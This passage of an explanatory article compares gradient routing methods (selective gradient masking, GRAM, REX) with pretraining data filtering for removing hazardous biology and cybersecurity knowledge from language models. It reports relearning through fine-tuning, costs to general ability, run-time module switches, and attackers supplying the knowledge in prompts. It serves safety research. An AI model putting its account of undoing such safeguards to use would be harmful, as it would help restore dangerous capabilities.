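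The score of 63.0% is almost the same as Qwen3.5's score after deletion but before cleanup (62.9%). For biology on Intern-S2, the corresponding scores were 64.6% and 64.3%. In both models, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but left the effect of the deletion intact. Gemma 4's score after fine-tuning (55.7%), however, stayed well below its score after deletion alone.

None of this was a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. An attacker would use the biology text that the researchers left out, and nobody has published a test of REX using that text.

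### The price in general ability

Masking gradients makes training less efficient, because some text can no longer improve most of the model. Shilov and colleagues estimate that their Wikipedia model needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance. A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argued that leading companies would prefer filtering because they would care most about performance.

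Filtering has a drawback too, because it can remove harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Using it would have removed over 8% of the training data. In their own experiment, the masked model predicted text about medicine, chemistry and the environment better than the strictly filtered one did. The choice between masking and filtering also depends on how many versions of the model a company needs. Masking produces two versions for about 105% of the cost of one training run, compared with 200% for filtering, but it saves nothing for a company that wants only the restricted version.

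Removing knowledge lowers accuracy most on related subjects. In REX's version of Qwen3.5 after deletion and cleanup, accuracy on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while accuracy on all the others fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. The average MMLU score fell by only about five points, but a medical student using the public version would notice the difference. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 also made it worse at math word problems. Its GSM8K score was 71.4% originally, 63.1% with the new experts in place and 53.6% without them, though fine-tuning reversed most of this loss.

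### Missing labels and knowledge in shared weights

The advantage over filtering depends on imperfect labels, but most experiments removed labels at random, whereas real classifiers make systematic mistakes. For example, a classifier might recognise virology textbooks but miss laboratory protocols, and the reserved weights might then never develop the features needed to absorb the protocols. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is the best evidence so far, because its labels came from a real classifier and masking still removed more biology than either filter did.

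Filtering is also improving. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so it can keep the harmless parts of a document. According to *DETER* (2026), this kind of filtering becomes more effective at larger scales and still works with noisy labels, given enough compute. The token-level filtering paper also likens gradient routing to safeguards added after training, because both depend on what the model has learned to represent. A filter relies instead on a separate classifier, which developers can test before training.

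The shared weights might also learn the subject. One commenter on the essay expected gradients passing back through the reserved weights to teach earlier layers the same material, and put the chance of significant learning of this kind at around 63%. Selective gradient masking prevents this for labelled text by blocking changes to shared weights in every layer, but unlabelled text can still change them. GRAM lets labelled text change them too, on half of the batches. REX starts from a model that has already learned the subject throughout its weights, which is probably why so much remained after the deletion.

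### Working out what was removed

A capable model might manage without the missing knowledge if a user pasted textbooks and papers into the prompt, or if it could work out some of the steps from general biology. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as filtered models are, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards.

Readers raised the same objection to GRAM when Roland and colleagues posted their work on a discussion site. One reply was that a company running the model could monitor prompts and notice someone supplying large amounts of virology. Providing millions of tokens of background would also cost the attacker more than asking a model that already knew the subject. This reply is persuasive for a model on a company's own servers, but nobody monitors the prompts of a downloaded one. The reply also weakens as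 models get better at reasoning from general knowledge. The GRAM experiments can't show how quickly that happens, because they stopped at 5 billion parameters and measured only text prediction.

### A run-time switch and deletion before release

A switch protects only while the provider alone holds the weights, because anyone else who obtains them can turn the modules back on. Roland and colleagues found that gradually raising a module's setting from zero to one restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model and left general performance unchanged. The protection therefore depends on the provider's security, including its control over the staff and software that set the switches.

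Once a developer has deleted the modules and published the rest of the model, the remaining protection is the difficulty of teaching it the subject again. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute. Selective gradient masking matched strict filtering in its relearning test, but the 92 million tokens used there are a modest amount of text for a well-funded group. *DETER* examines whether developers could use the text they would otherwise filter out to make a model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

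Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The results for REX suggest that a provider could protect such a service by keeping the removable experts in place during fine-tuning, then switching them off before the customer uses the model. On Qwen3.5, this approach gave a biology score of 42.8%, compared with 63.0% when the experts were absent during fine-tuning. But a malicious customer would supply biology text, and the method would then depend on the router sending those tokens to the removable experts.
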